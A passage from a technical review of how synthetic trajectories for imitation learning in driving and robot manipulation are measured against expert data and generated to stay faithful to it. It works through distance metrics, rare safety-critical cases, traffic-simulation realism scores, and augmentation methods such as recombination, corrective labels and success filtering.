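or 50.5 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. High accuracy does not show that a difference matters, since the classifier may rely on something harmless such as rounding. Some training methods use a similar classifier, or discriminator, to give more weight to samples that resemble the expert's.

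Precision and recall measure two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of synthetic samples that lie close to some expert sample, and recall is the share of expert samples that lie close to some synthetic one. If "close" means within a radius of 0.2 m/s², A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.99, and B has 1 for both. If the radius is 0.05 m/s², B has 0 for both. Developers often set the radius for each sample by the distance to its nearest neighbours in the same dataset. An isolated sample, such as a rare emergency, then gets a very large radius and may match samples that are very different from it.

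### Physical consistency and usefulness for training

None of these measures directly tests whether a trajectory could occur. Dynamics error does, using a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action:

eₜ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖

A car travelling at 20 m/s should move 2 m between frames a tenth of a second apart. If it moves 2.5 m where two recordings meet, the dynamics error is 0.5 m. If the other 99 steps in a 100-step trajectory have no error, the mean is only 5 mm, so developers should look at the largest errors as well as the mean. They also need the dynamics model's error on expert data for comparison, because no model is exact. The main weakness of dynamics error is that it does not detect wrong actions, or collisions with objects the model leaves out.

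Another approach is to train a policy only on synthetic data and test its predictions on held-out expert data. Suppose the policy can tell from its observations when the expert brakes. Trained on A, it always predicts 0, so its mean squared error is 0.01 × 8² = 0.64. Trained on B, it is always wrong by 0.1, so its mean squared error is 0.01. B therefore ranks better on squared error, but A ranks better on mean absolute error, with 0.08 against 0.1. This test measures usefulness more directly than a distance does, but it is open-loop and covers only states the expert visited, not those that developers added on purpose.

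| Measure | A: no braking | B: everything shifted by 0.1 | Worse dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 | B |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | B |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, σ = 1 | 0.014 | 0.099 | B |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 0.64 | 0.01 | A |
| Best classifier accuracy | 50.5% | 100% | B |
| Recall within 0.2 m/s² | 0.99 | 1 | A |
| Mean squared error on expert data | 0.64 | 0.01 | A |

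### Measuring rare situations separately

B scores worse than A on four of the seven measures in the table, although A has none of the emergency stops. Suppose a safety-critical group makes up a share α of the samples, and the synthetic data are wrong by d on average within that group and perfect elsewhere. The overall Wasserstein-1 distance is then at most αd, so an average error of 8 m/s² in 1 per cent of samples adds at most 0.08 m/s² to the distance.

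For the same reason, a small overall distance guarantees only limited accuracy in the worst outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most ε, the averages of the worst share α of outcomes differ by at most ε/α. They state the result for total reward, but it holds for any outcome measured by a single number. For A, the bound is 0.08 / 0.01 = 8 m/s², which equals the actual error. For B, the bound is 10 m/s², but the actual error is 0.1 m/s². To guarantee an error of at most 0.5 m/s² in the average of the worst 1 per cent, the overall distance would have to be 0.005 m/s² or less.

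Developers should therefore measure the difference within each safety-critical group as well as overall, and report how common each group is in each dataset. They should define the groups by state, for example as all frames in which the car would hit something within two seconds at its current speed. A group defined as "frames with hard braking" would leave out the frames in which the synthetic driver should have braked but did not.

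The share and the distance together show what is wrong with A. If A contains no dangerous scenes, the group's share is 0 instead of 1 per cent, and the data lack state coverage. If A contains the scenes but their acceleration labels are 0, the share is right but the distance within the group is 8, and the data lack action fidelity. For B, the share is right and the distance is 0.1.

### Sample size, correlated frames and features

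Sampling errors are also largest for rare groups. A sample of 100 independent expert frames has a 37 per cent chance of containing no braking (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and A would then match it perfectly.

The number of samples needed depends on the test. The standard error of a classifier's accuracy on m held-out samples is about 0.5 / √m, so an accuracy of 50.5 per cent is two standard errors above chance only with about 40,000 samples. Counting the emergency stops requires far fewer samples. If A braked as often as the expert, there would be only a 0.7 per cent chance of seeing no braking in 500 independent frames.

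Frames from the same drive are not independent. An emergency stop from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames at ten frames per second. If 1 per cent of 10,000 frames show emergency braking, those 100 frames might come from only four stops. An error estimate that treats them as 100 independent samples would be much too optimistic. Developers can estimate the uncertainty better by resampling whole drives instead of frames. In a classifier test, they should also keep each drive and all synthetic trajectories made from it together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a drive it has already seen.

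The difference between synthetic and expert data is harder to estimate when each sample has many components. The error in a Wasserstein distance estimated from n samples with d components can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). With ten components, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as many samples. Comparing features of the samples instead reduces the number of components, but the features may leave out the difference that matters.

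*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of features can matter. A robot policy learned ten tasks in turn, and the researchers retested it on earlier tasks under changed conditions, such as different lighting or camera angles. Success under these conditions often fell to about zero after the policy had learned one or two more tasks. The researchers also measured how similar the policy's features were just after it learned a task and at the end of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the part of the network that processes images, this similarity differed by at most 0.02 between ordinary and changed conditions. The difference was larger in the part that produces actions, so a developer who looked only at image features would have seen little sign of the problem.

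Ruiz and colleagues also computed the maximum mean discrepancy between features from ordinary and changed conditions. They found that the discrepancy followed a similar pattern across tasks and stages of training for every kind of change, but they did not report whether the discrepancy predicted success. They trained the policy only once and describe their analysis of its features as correlational.

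A useful check on all these errors is to split the expert data into two halves by drive and measure the distance between the halves. This shows how large the distance can be when both datasets come from the expert. If a synthetic dataset is no farther from the expert data than the halves are from each other, the test cannot detect a difference between the synthetic and expert data.

### Generated demonstrations and the random-policy baseline

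Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, measured the Fréchet distance of generated demonstrations but did not report this check. Their method is a form of adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator learns to tell expert behaviour from the policy's, and the policy gets a reward for behaviour that the discriminator scores as expert. The discriminator is a diffusion model, so it can also generate new state-action pairs. The researchers keep a generated pair if the discriminator scores it as more expert-like than the average real pair. They call the kept pairs pseudo-expert demonstrations and use seven for each real one.

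On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the distance between the generated and expert demonstrations was measured using features from another agent's network, which had been trained to predict future reward. This distance fell during training to a minimum of 85.4, compared with 304.7 for a policy that acted at random.

The random policy is a weak baseline because a hopping robot that acts at random soon falls over. Even a mediocre policy that keeps the robot upright and moving forward would probably produce data closer to the expert's. The comparison therefore shows that the generated pairs are better than random, but not that they are close to the expert's. A distance of 85.4 would be excellent if two halves of the expert data were 80 apart, but poor if they were 2 apart. Data from a partly trained policy, or expert data with added noise, would have been more informative baselines.

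With one expert trajectory, SD2AIL reached a reward of 3,441 on Hopper, compared with 3,402 for the expert. The policy also practised in the simulator, so this result does not test the generated data alone. The researchers tested the method's parts separately on a simulated walking robot. Generated demonstrations without the method's sampling scheme gave a peak reward of 4,557, while the sampling scheme with only real demonstrations gave 4,907. Both did better than the earlier method that SD2AIL builds on, and combining them gave the best result.

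### Do smaller distances mean safer behaviour?

*MIMIC-D* allows distances to be compared with collisions, though the distances are between the trajectories of the expert and those of trained policies, not between training datasets. In that paper, Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of simulated agents to swap places around a central obstacle. For each agent, they measured the Wasserstein distance between expert and policy trajectories, using the Fréchet distance between curves as the cost.

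| Policy | Distance, agent 1 | Distance, agent 2 | Collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.93 | 1.72 | 98 |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.67 | 7.99 | 99 |
| Diffusion, each agent ignores the other | 1.20 | 1.74 | 52 |
| MIMIC-D, each agent observes the other | 1.50 | 1.24 | 15 |

The two diffusion methods have similar distances from the expert data, but one collides more than three times as often. Collisions depend on what both agents do at the same time, which a distance computed separately for each agent doesn't capture. Each agent can pass on each side as often as the expert did and still collide by choosing the same side as the other agent. In four of the six ways the experts swapped places, one agent also had to yield to the other, and the Fréchet distance between curves is insensitive to this kind of timing. A distance between joint trajectories, which include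 both agents' positions at each moment, would probably have distinguished the methods better.

In a task where three agents crossed paths, the ranking was partly reversed. The adversarial method's distances from the expert data were 1.6 to 3 times those of the diffusion agents that ignored each other. But the adversarial method had fewer close encounters, defined as those within half the minimum distance between agents in the demonstrations, with 32 in 100 runs compared with 61 for the diffusion agents. MIMIC-D had the smallest distances from the expert data and no close encounters.

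A distance is also useful only if the reference is good. In *EXPERTGEN*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy on 1,000 synthetic demonstrations of each of several robot-arm tasks, then improved it by reinforcement learning in simulation. To check that the robot still moved in a similar way, they compared the actions of the original and improved policies in the same states using the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and takes the square root.

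On a task where the robot lifts a peach, the improved policy's distance from the original was only 0.04, but it succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 28.5 per cent for the original. A small average difference in actions can therefore accompany a large difference in results. On a harder task, where the robot puts an object into a closed drawer, the original policy succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts. A rival method stayed closer to the original, at a distance of 0.24, and almost never succeeded, while the improved policy was further away, at 0.39, and succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. The improved policy had to move away from the original because the original almost always failed. The original was trained on synthetic data and was not an expert, so distance from it measures how well the training preserved the original behaviour, not action fidelity.

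### Realism of simulated traffic

The most detailed measure of this kind in automated driving comes from Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a benchmark for simulated road users. An entrant receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every road user in the scene. The benchmark then measures how probable the recorded future is under the distribution of simulated futures, since there is only one real future and not a set to compare with the simulated set.

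The current version, from 2025, uses ten features:

- Motion: speed, acceleration, and the angular versions of both.
- Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest road user, and time to collision.
- Road: leaving the drivable area, distance to the road edge, and driving through a red light, which is new in this version.

For each feature and moment, the benchmark estimates a distribution p̂ₜ from the 32 simulated values and finds the probability it gives to the recorded value xₜ. It then averages the logarithms over time, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains, leaving out moments without a valid recording. If vₜ is 1 for valid moments and 0 for others, the score for a feature is

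m = exp(Σₜ vₜ log p̂ₜ(xₜ) / Σₜ vₜ)

The overall realism score is a weighted average of the ten feature scores. Collisions and leaving the road have higher weights because they are important for safety, according to *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025). For example, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists a weight of 0.25 for leaving the road and 0.05 for speed.

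Even a perfect simulator would not score 1. If real drivers turned left half the time and right the other half, a perfect simulation would give each recorded turn a probability of 0.5. Scores are therefore more useful when compared with those of other methods. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.40 for a baseline in which everyone moves at constant velocity. SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.65 on the 2024 version of the benchmark in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Pei and colleagues' model led the 2025 ranking with 0.79 when they submitted it.

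*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers this benchmark to nuPlan's scores as a measure of human-likeness, because nuPlan's scores mostly measure whether driving stays within fixed limits. But human-likeness differs from safety, and the realism score is not very sensitive to rare collisions. Suppose the recorded car did not collide but the simulated car collides in 1 of 32 futures. The probability of "no collision" is then about 31/32, or 0.97. If collisions have a weight of 0.25, eliminating the collision would raise the overall score by only about 0.008.

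Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) directly compared the realism and safety of driving policies in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other and are rewarded for reaching their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. In some versions, a penalty kept the policy close to one cloned from human driving. In simulated traffic that replayed human drives, they compared these policies with an imitation model trained on the full dataset of about 500,000 scenes.

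The imitation model had the highest realism score, 0.755, and caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. Self-play with 30 minutes or more of human data was less realistic, at about 0.725, but caused collisions in 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. Self-play without human data was worst on both measures, at 0.68 and 2.1 per cent. The realism score therefore identified the most dangerous of the three approaches but not the safest. This is a small comparison, and the self-play policies had an advantage in safety because their reward penalised collisions directly.

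There is little evidence that these distances predict closed-loop performance. In the driving comparison by Wang and colleagues, distance from the recorded path was no better than chance at ranking policies. In the robot and traffic experiments, very poor policies were also far from the expert, but distance did not track performance among the better ones. Most of these experiments also measured the behaviour of trained policies rather than the training data. To test whether a distance can help developers choose training data, researchers would have to produce many synthetic datasets, measure each one's distance from the expert data, train the same kind of policy on each, and compare the distances with the policies' closed-loop failures.

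A measure also becomes less informative once developers train on it. Pei and colleagues used the realism score as the reward in one stage of training, then added another stage of imitation to bring the model back towards the recorded data. Their high score shows that the method achieved its aim, but it is not independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic in ways the ten features leave out.

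## How can new trajectories be made to stay faithful to the expert?

A distance can reveal a faulty dataset only after the dataset exists. Developers can also generate trajectories in ways meant to keep the actions close to the expert's from the start. These methods take actions from other recordings, a model of how the machine moves, the expert's optimisation program, or attempts that completed the task. Each method assumes something about what the expert would have done in unrecorded states, and its labels can be wrong where that assumption fails.

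### Recombining similar recordings

Random changes to a recorded path, such as moving its midpoint, can produce a path that no expert would drive. In *Augmenting Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios while Preserving Similarity to Expert Trajectories*, Mirkhani, Khamidehi and Rezaee (2024) instead give one recorded path the shape of another.

The first step is to group similar recordings. Each recording is a three-second segment that lists the car's speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turn ten times a second. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress each segment into a short code and then reconstruct the segment from that code. It uses LSTM units, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the codes around a set number of centres.

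The researchers manually merged groups that looked alike. For city junctions, the resulting groups were approaching a turn, leaving a turn, and stopping or starting. For congested motorways, they were changing lanes, and speeding up or slowing down with the traffic. The researchers call these groups safety-critical because many of their planner's failures came from them.

The program then takes two segments from the same group, an original and a guide. It rotates, scales and shifts the guide until its first and last points coincide with those of the original:

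x′ = A(R x_guide) + B

where R is the rotation, A the scaling and B the shift. The new segment has the guide's shape, and its fixed ends let it join the rest of the original recording. A group of n segments can produce up to n(n − 1) new ones, so 100 segments give at most 9,900.

The program rejects a pair if the two parents differ too much in average speed or in position along or across the road. It also rejects a new trajectory that hits another road user at any time step. The paper also lists checks on comfort and traffic rules, but the researchers had implemented only the collision check.

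The method assumes that drivers who moved alike in similar places were responding to similar situations, so that either could have driven the other's path. But its groups and thresholds ignore surrounding traffic. Suppose that, at the same spot, one driver brakes early because the car in front has stopped, and another brakes late because a gap is closing slowly. The program can assign the late braking to the first driver, and the resulting trajectory passes the collision check even if the car stops a few centimetres from the one in front.

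The transformation can also produce physically impossible motion. Matching the two end points determines the rotation, scaling and shift, so the program can't also match the speed or direction at the ends. Suppose both parents cover 60 m in three seconds, the original at a steady 20 m/s and the guide while slowing from 22 to 18 m/s. The new segment starts at 22 m/s, but the car was travelling at 20 m/s just before it. A change of 2 m/s between frames a tenth of a second apart is an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity. The parents' speeds differ by only 1 m/s on average, so the pair could well pass the speed threshold.

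Mirkhani and colleagues trained a planner with and without the new trajectories and tested it in closed loop on difficult scenes. The table gives the mean and spread over three training runs.

| Setting | Groups with added trajectories | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | None | 75.4 ± 5.4% | 23.4 ± 5.2% |
| Motorway | Lane changes | 71.9 ± 4.0% | 26.4 ± 4.2% |
| Motorway | Speed changes | 74.0 ± 4.8% | 25.3 ± 4.2% |
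| Motorway | Both | 68.0 ± 5.3% | 31.0 ± 4.8% |
| Motorway | Both, by upsampling | 86.5 ± 4.1% | 12.1 ± 4.0% |
| City | None | 40.3 ± 6.1% | 54.7 ± 5.4% |
| City | Turns | 35.0 ± 2.4% | 61.7 ± 2.1% |
| City | Speed changes | 35.7 ± 1.2% | 59.7 ± 1.2% |
| City | Both | 36.7 ± 4.0% | 61.3 ± 4.2% |

Every version with recombined trajectories did better on average than the version without, but three runs are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. On the motorway, collisions fell by 7.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.4. In the city, adding both groups reduced collisions by 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.2.

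The contrast with upsampling is clearer. Recombination led to 18.5 points fewer collisions than upsampling the same groups, with a standard error of about 3.9. Both methods make the rare groups more common, and recombination did so by setting each group's share in proportion to the square root of its original share, which would turn a 90 to 10 split into 75 to 25. If upsampling used similar shares, the new shapes must have caused the difference, since making the rare groups more common did harm on its own. However, Mirkhani and colleagues don't say whether upsampling meant repeating trajectories or interpolating between them. The method they cite interpolates, which can itself create unnatural trajectories.

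As in several earlier tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, which may have caused some of the collisions. The researchers also chose difficult test scenes, which is why even the best motorway planner crashed in two thirds of them.

The method imposes similarity to the expert through thresholds on the two parents. The researchers didn't measure how close the finished trajectories were to real ones.

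### Labels that lead back to the recording

Recombined segments start and end where a driver has been. To teach a policy what to do further away, *CCIL: Continuity-based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for nearby states from which one action would bring the machine back to a recorded state. Guo and colleagues' city-driving method has the same acronym but is otherwise unrelated.

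The researchers first train a network f̂ to predict how the state changes after an action, using only the expert's recordings. If f is the true change, then

s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t), a(t))

Training penalises the network if its prediction changes too sharply when the state changes slightly. The "continuity" in the method's name refers to this constraint, which reflects how most machines respond to a slightly different state or action with a slightly different movement.

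The method can then create labels in two ways. A "BackTrack" label keeps the expert's action a* in a recorded state s* and searches for another state s_G from which the same action would lead to s*:

s_G + f̂(s_G, a*) = s*

A "DisturbedAction" label is made by slightly changing the expert's action, then searching for a starting state from which the changed action leads to the expert's next state.

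For BackTrack labels, the model's error at the new state is at most

ε + (K₁ + K₂) ‖s_G − s*‖

where ε is its error at the recorded state, and K₁ and K₂ limit how fast the learned and true changes vary with the state. The error can therefore grow with distance from the recording, so the program rejects any label whose state is too far away. On a simulated pendulum, where the researchers knew the true dynamics, the labels missed their target states by 0.024 on average, within a calculated bound of 0.065.

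The guarantee covers where the action leads, but not whether the expert would choose it. In the one-variable example above, the state follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the expert applies u = −0.7x. At x = 0.1 the expert's action is −0.07. With a perfect model, BackTrack finds that the same action leads from x = 0.142 to x = 0.1, so it labels x = 0.142 with −0.07. The expert would have applied −0.099 there, so the label is a correction, but a weaker one than the expert's.

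DisturbedAction has the opposite error. The expert's action at x = 0.1 leads to 0.05. If the program changes that action to −0.08, it pairs it with x = 0.108, the state from which −0.08 also leads to 0.05. The expert would have applied −0.076 there. Around the recorded state, the program's labels change by 1.2 per unit of x, compared with 0.7 for the expert's actions, so a policy trained on these labels would correct small deviations more sharply than the expert does.

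A model learned from expert data alone may also fail to separate the effects of the state and the action, because the expert's action always depends on the state in the same way. In the example, every recorded step halves x, so a model that predicts x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) whatever the action fits perfectly. With this model, BackTrack would label x = 0.2 with the action −0.07. The model predicts that this leads to 0.1, but the system would reach 0.17. The error of 0.07 equals the bound, because ε is 0, the two rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.1. The researchers used a rejection distance of 0.01 in all their tasks, which would have removed this label.

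Continuity fails at contacts, for example when a foot hits the ground or a ball bounces off a wall. The method tries to exclude these regions. With a wall added to the pendulum, the labels still helped, but less than before.

In a racing simulator, a policy trained with CCIL on a single demonstration completed 56 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for plain behaviour cloning and 39 per cent for a simpler method that adds noise to the state and keeps the expert's action. The simpler method scored higher than CCIL on three of eight walking and manipulation tasks. On a hovering drone, CCIL scored better than plain cloning (−96 million against −108 million), but the expert scored −1,104, so neither policy came near competent flight. Ke and colleagues also warn that corrections can confine a robot to a small part of the expert's states and make it fail the task.

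Ma, Auddy and Toussaint, in *Velocity Field Based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning*, choose the correction by formula instead of searching for it. Around each demonstrated path they define a velocity for every state x:

ẋ = −α∇d(x) + ḟ(t)

Here d(x) is the distance to the path and ḟ(t) is the demonstration's velocity at the corresponding point. The first term pulls the robot towards the path and the second moves it forward. The researchers start a simulated arm away from the path, let it follow this field, and record the camera images and actions.

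The developer chooses the strength α, which nothing in the demonstration determines. If d is ordinary distance, the arm approaches the path at speed α. A car half a metre off line would return in one second with α = 0.5 m/s and in five seconds with α = 0.1 m/s. Both corrections are valid, but at most one resembles what a particular driver does.

The early results come from one simulated task, lifting a cube. The researchers added 500 trajectories from the velocity field to 200 demonstrations from a motion planner. They compared this dataset with 700 planner demonstrations that began from random arm positions, and tested the policy trained on each dataset by moving the cube during the attempt.

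| When the cube moved | Policy | Demonstrations only | With velocity field | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30 | Simple network | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| Step 30 | Diffusion | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Step 70 | Simple network | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Step 70 | Diffusion | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The velocity field helped in every row, but collecting more demonstrations from the planner worked about as well, and much better in the last row. If the expert is a program that can solve the task from any starting position, a formula that imitates its recoveries has little advantage unless the program is slow.

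### Labels from the expert's own optimisation

Model predictive control is often slow because the controller solves an optimization problem at every step. It uses a model of the machine to find the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective over the next few seconds, within limits such as maximum force, and then applies only the first action. Engineers may train a network to copy this expert because the network computes actions faster. They can compute the expert's action in any state where the problem has a solution, but a grid with ten values for each of 12 state variables would require solving it 10¹² times.

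Krishnamoorthy (2023), in *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation*, computes a few solutions exactly and derives the rest from them. Let p be the controller's input, which includes the current state, and let z*(p) be the full solution, which includes the action. At the best solution, a set of optimality conditions holds, written φ(z*, p) = 0. They must still hold if p changes slightly, so the solution has to change at the rate

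H = −(∂φ/∂z)⁻¹ ∂φ/∂p

A neighbouring solution is then approximately

z*(p + Δp) ≈ z*(p) + H Δp

The solver has already done most of the work of inverting the first matrix, and one H serves any number of neighbours.

For example, suppose the one-variable expert chooses its action u by minimising (1.2x + u)² + 0.714u², which penalises both the next distance from the target and the effort. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the optimality condition 2.4x + 3.43u = 0. So H is −2.4 / 3.43 = −0.7, which is the expert's rule. With this H, a single solution is enough to label every other state.

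Most controllers aren't linear, and for these the formula's error is at most L‖Δp‖² for some constant L, so doubling the distance from the exact solution can quadruple the error. To remove this dependence, Krishnamoorthy adds correction steps that repeatedly solve a linear approximation of the optimality conditions until the remaining error in those conditions falls below a tolerance the developer sets.

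In one test, the expert controlled a pendulum by applying a torque. The table shows the computing time and the largest torque error across about 10,000 states, for different numbers of states that the program solved exactly at the start.

| Exact solutions | First-order formula | With correction steps | Time to solve every state exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 in 4.9 s | 0.0074 in 12 s | 466 s |
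| 9 | 12.5 in 0.45 s | 0.028 in 8.7 s | 456 s |
| 1 | 79.9 in 0.15 s | 0.018 in 13 s | 543 s |

Going from a 10 × 10 grid of exact solutions to a 3 × 3 grid makes the distances about 3.3 times larger, so the errors should grow about 11-fold, and they grew 9-fold. Policies trained on the uncorrected labels also controlled the pendulum worse as the distances grew. For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, labelling 10,020 samples took 850 seconds by solving each one exactly, 100 seconds using the formula with corrections, and 2.3 seconds using the formula alone.

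The formula assumes that the same limits are in force at both states. Suppose again that the one-variable expert can't apply more than 0.7 in either direction. Its action is then −0.7 for any x above 1, so H is zero there. A program that starts from x = 1.2 and labels x = 0.5 would assign −0.7, twice the expert's −0.35. Starting from x = 0.9, it would label x = 1.1 with −0.77, which the machine can't execute.

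Krishnamoorthy suggests discarding samples where the set of active limits changes. The remaining labels are accurate, but the dataset may have gaps around states where the controller reaches a limit. In a safety-critical system, such a limit may be full braking or the minimum distance to an obstacle, so the developer should solve the control problem exactly at those states.

Correction steps can also preserve the wrong choice between solutions. They search near the starting guess, but the controller may have several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the exact solution passes on the left, neighbouring trajectories may do the same even in states where the controller would have switched to the right. Both paths satisfy the optimality conditions, so a small remaining error doesn't show that a trajectory follows the path the controller would have chosen.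 The pendulum results show no sign of this problem.

When the expert is an optimisation program, this method comes closest to guaranteeing action fidelity, because the labels satisfy the expert's own criterion. A human driver has no known cost function. Engineers could infer one from recordings, but the labels would be only as good as that inference.

### Keeping only successful attempts

In robot manipulation, developers often adapt a human demonstration to a new scene, have a simulated robot try it, and keep the trajectory if the task succeeds. MimicGen, introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. *DISCODEMO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reimplements MimicGen for comparison with its own method.

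Their version splits a demonstration into segments, each tied to one object, such as grasping a banana and then placing it in a bowl. In a new scene the banana lies elsewhere, so the program moves the gripper's path along with it:

T′_gripper = T′_object · T_object⁻¹ · T_gripper

Each T is a position and orientation, and a prime marks the new scene. The gripper therefore approaches the banana from the same side and distance as in the demonstration. The program calculates the joint angles for this path, interpolates smoothly between the segments, and replays the gripper's recorded opening and closing.

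The assumption is that the right movement depends only on the gripper's position relative to the object. This fails if the new path runs into a shelf, if the arm can't reach the required angle, or if the contact forces change with the scene. The simulated attempt catches many of these failures. But no demonstrator made the interpolated movements between segments, and the robot may succeed in spite of them.

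A robot can complete a task roughly, so success is weak evidence that it behaves like the expert. DiscoDemo, a method from Park and colleagues, shows how common this can be. It trains a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, helped by 20 human demonstrations per task, and then uses the robot's successful attempts to train a separate policy whose only inputs are camera images and the robot's joint and gripper state. A safety filter discards attempts with any unintended contact above 50 newtons, or above 20 newtons for 150 milliseconds. It also limits the force in peg-insertion tasks.

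Only 31 per cent of the successful attempts at placing a banana in a bowl passed the filter, as did 24 per cent of those at inserting a peg. A developer who checked only for success would have kept the rest as demonstrations too. Penalising rough contact during the robot's training raised the pass rates to 50 and 46 per cent, so training alone did not solve the problem.

A filter removes only the faults it measures. In the peg task, the filter alone reduced average unintended contact from 73 to 3.3 newton-seconds and average board displacement from 10.5 to 2.2 cm. Adding the training penalty reduced contact further, to 1.2 newton-seconds, but displacement rose to 5.9 cm because the penalty acted mainly on contact forces and left the board free to move.

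Keeping successes also changes how often situations appear in the data. If scene c makes up a share p(c) of the attempts and the robot succeeds there with probability y(c), its share of the kept data is

p(c) y(c) / Σ p(c′) y(c′)

Suppose half of the scenes are easy, with a 90 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent success rate. If only successful trajectories are kept, 90 per cent of them will come from easy scenes. Generating trajectories until 3,000 succeed doesn't correct this. Park and colleagues point out that a low success rate limits where a developer can collect useful data, even if the final dataset is just as large. To restore the balance, a developer would have to attempt the hard scenes nine times as often as the easy ones, and scenes in which the robot never succeeds would still be missing.

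A large dataset of successes can also contain too few scenes if it includes several variants of each trajectory. Park and colleagues tested their version of PGDG, a 2026 method that slightly bends MimicGen's trajectories and keeps up to three successful variants of each. With the total fixed at 3,000 trajectories, the dataset covered fewer starting positions than MimicGen's. Policies trained on it succeeded in 29 per cent of simulated attempts on average, compared with 39 per cent for MimicGen, though the smaller range of scenes may not be the only cause.

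DiscoDemo's policies succeeded in 62 per cent of simulated attempts and 78 per cent of attempts on a real robot. Without its reward for finding varied solutions, the same method reached 40 per cent in simulation and 39 per cent on the real robot. That version made short, direct movements, but its data covered few other ways to do the task. When the researchers gave variety too much weight, the robot generating the data completed the tasks less reliably, and the trained policies got worse.

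These results also make it less clear what being faithful to the expert means. Policies trained on MimicGen's data could take a roundabout path to the banana, apparently inherited from the human demonstrations. DiscoDemo's policies moved more directly and succeeded more often, although a reward had shaped their training data and no human had chosen the movements. A competent expert placing a banana may aim only to succeed efficiently and without rough contact. But it is hard to write down everything that counts as competent driving in traffic.

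*One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (Zhou and Jia, 2025) generates new trajectories without a simulator. The method divides a single demonstration with a two-armed robot into movements that stay the same in every scene, such as screwing or pressing, and movements that depend on an object's position, such as grasping. For each new arrangement of real objects, it uses a camera to estimate their positions and moves the grasp to match. It also adjusts the end of the movement to the size of the new object.

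The program then checks that the arms can reach the new positions and that a planner can find a path without collisions. Because the robot does not replay the result, the researchers can produce thousands of demonstrations within hours. However, these checks show only that the movement is possible, so a trajectory that tips a bottle a little too far from the cup would pass both. The method also ignores accelerations, on the assumption that the robot moves slowly enough for them not to matter, so it is less suitable for tasks in which a liquid sloshes or an object swings.

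### When the demonstrator is not good enough

The methods so far treat the recorded expert as worth copying, or at least as a good starting point. If the recordings contain unsafe behaviour, a faithful generator reproduces it. For example, if a driver follows the car in front too closely in 30 per cent of recorded drives, a generative model that matches the recordings perfectly will do the same in 30 per cent of its drives, and will still score highly on any measure of distribution fidelity.

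*OASIS* (2024), a method for learning safe behaviour from a fixed dataset, therefore deliberately changes the data distribution. It trains a conditional diffusion model to generate trajectories with specified rewards and safety costs. The developer then uses the model to generate trajectories with high reward and low safety cost, and trains a policy on those instead of the original data.

Ideally, conditioning on safety leaves the form of the safe trajectories alone and changes only how common they are:

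p(trajectory | safe) = p(trajectory) / p(safe)

for every safe trajectory, and zero for the others. In the example, each safe drive becomes 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as common. The driver's manner of steering and braking in those drives is preserved, while the close following disappears.

This works only if the recordings contain enough safe behaviour to learn from. If every fast drive in the dataset involved close following, the model has no examples of driving that is both fast and safe. When asked for such a drive, it may produce a trajectory that looks plausible but is impossible, or one that is unsafe in a way the cost doesn't measure.

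The cost also has to measure risk, not only outcomes. Suppose the driver sometimes overtakes just before a blind bend, and one such manoeuvre in 100 ends in a collision. If the cost counts only collisions, requiring no collision removes 1 per cent of these manoeuvres and keeps the other 99 per cent as examples of safe driving. A cost that counts overtaking without a clear view would remove them all.

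Being faithful to the recorded driver is different here from being faithful to a competent expert. The total variation distance between the original drives and the safe ones is 0.3, the share of drives with close following, so a developer who minimised that distance would put the unsafe drives back. A better reference would be the safe part of the recordings, or separate recordings of a driver whose behaviour the developer wants to copy.

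## How should expert and synthetic data be filtered, weighted and mixed?

After adding trajectories, developers have to decide how much each one should count in training. The simplest choice is to pool all the data and weight every example equally. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, extend the pooling experiments described earlier by working out how much this can harm the learned policy. They measure the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected performance minus the learned policy's.

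### The cost of pooling

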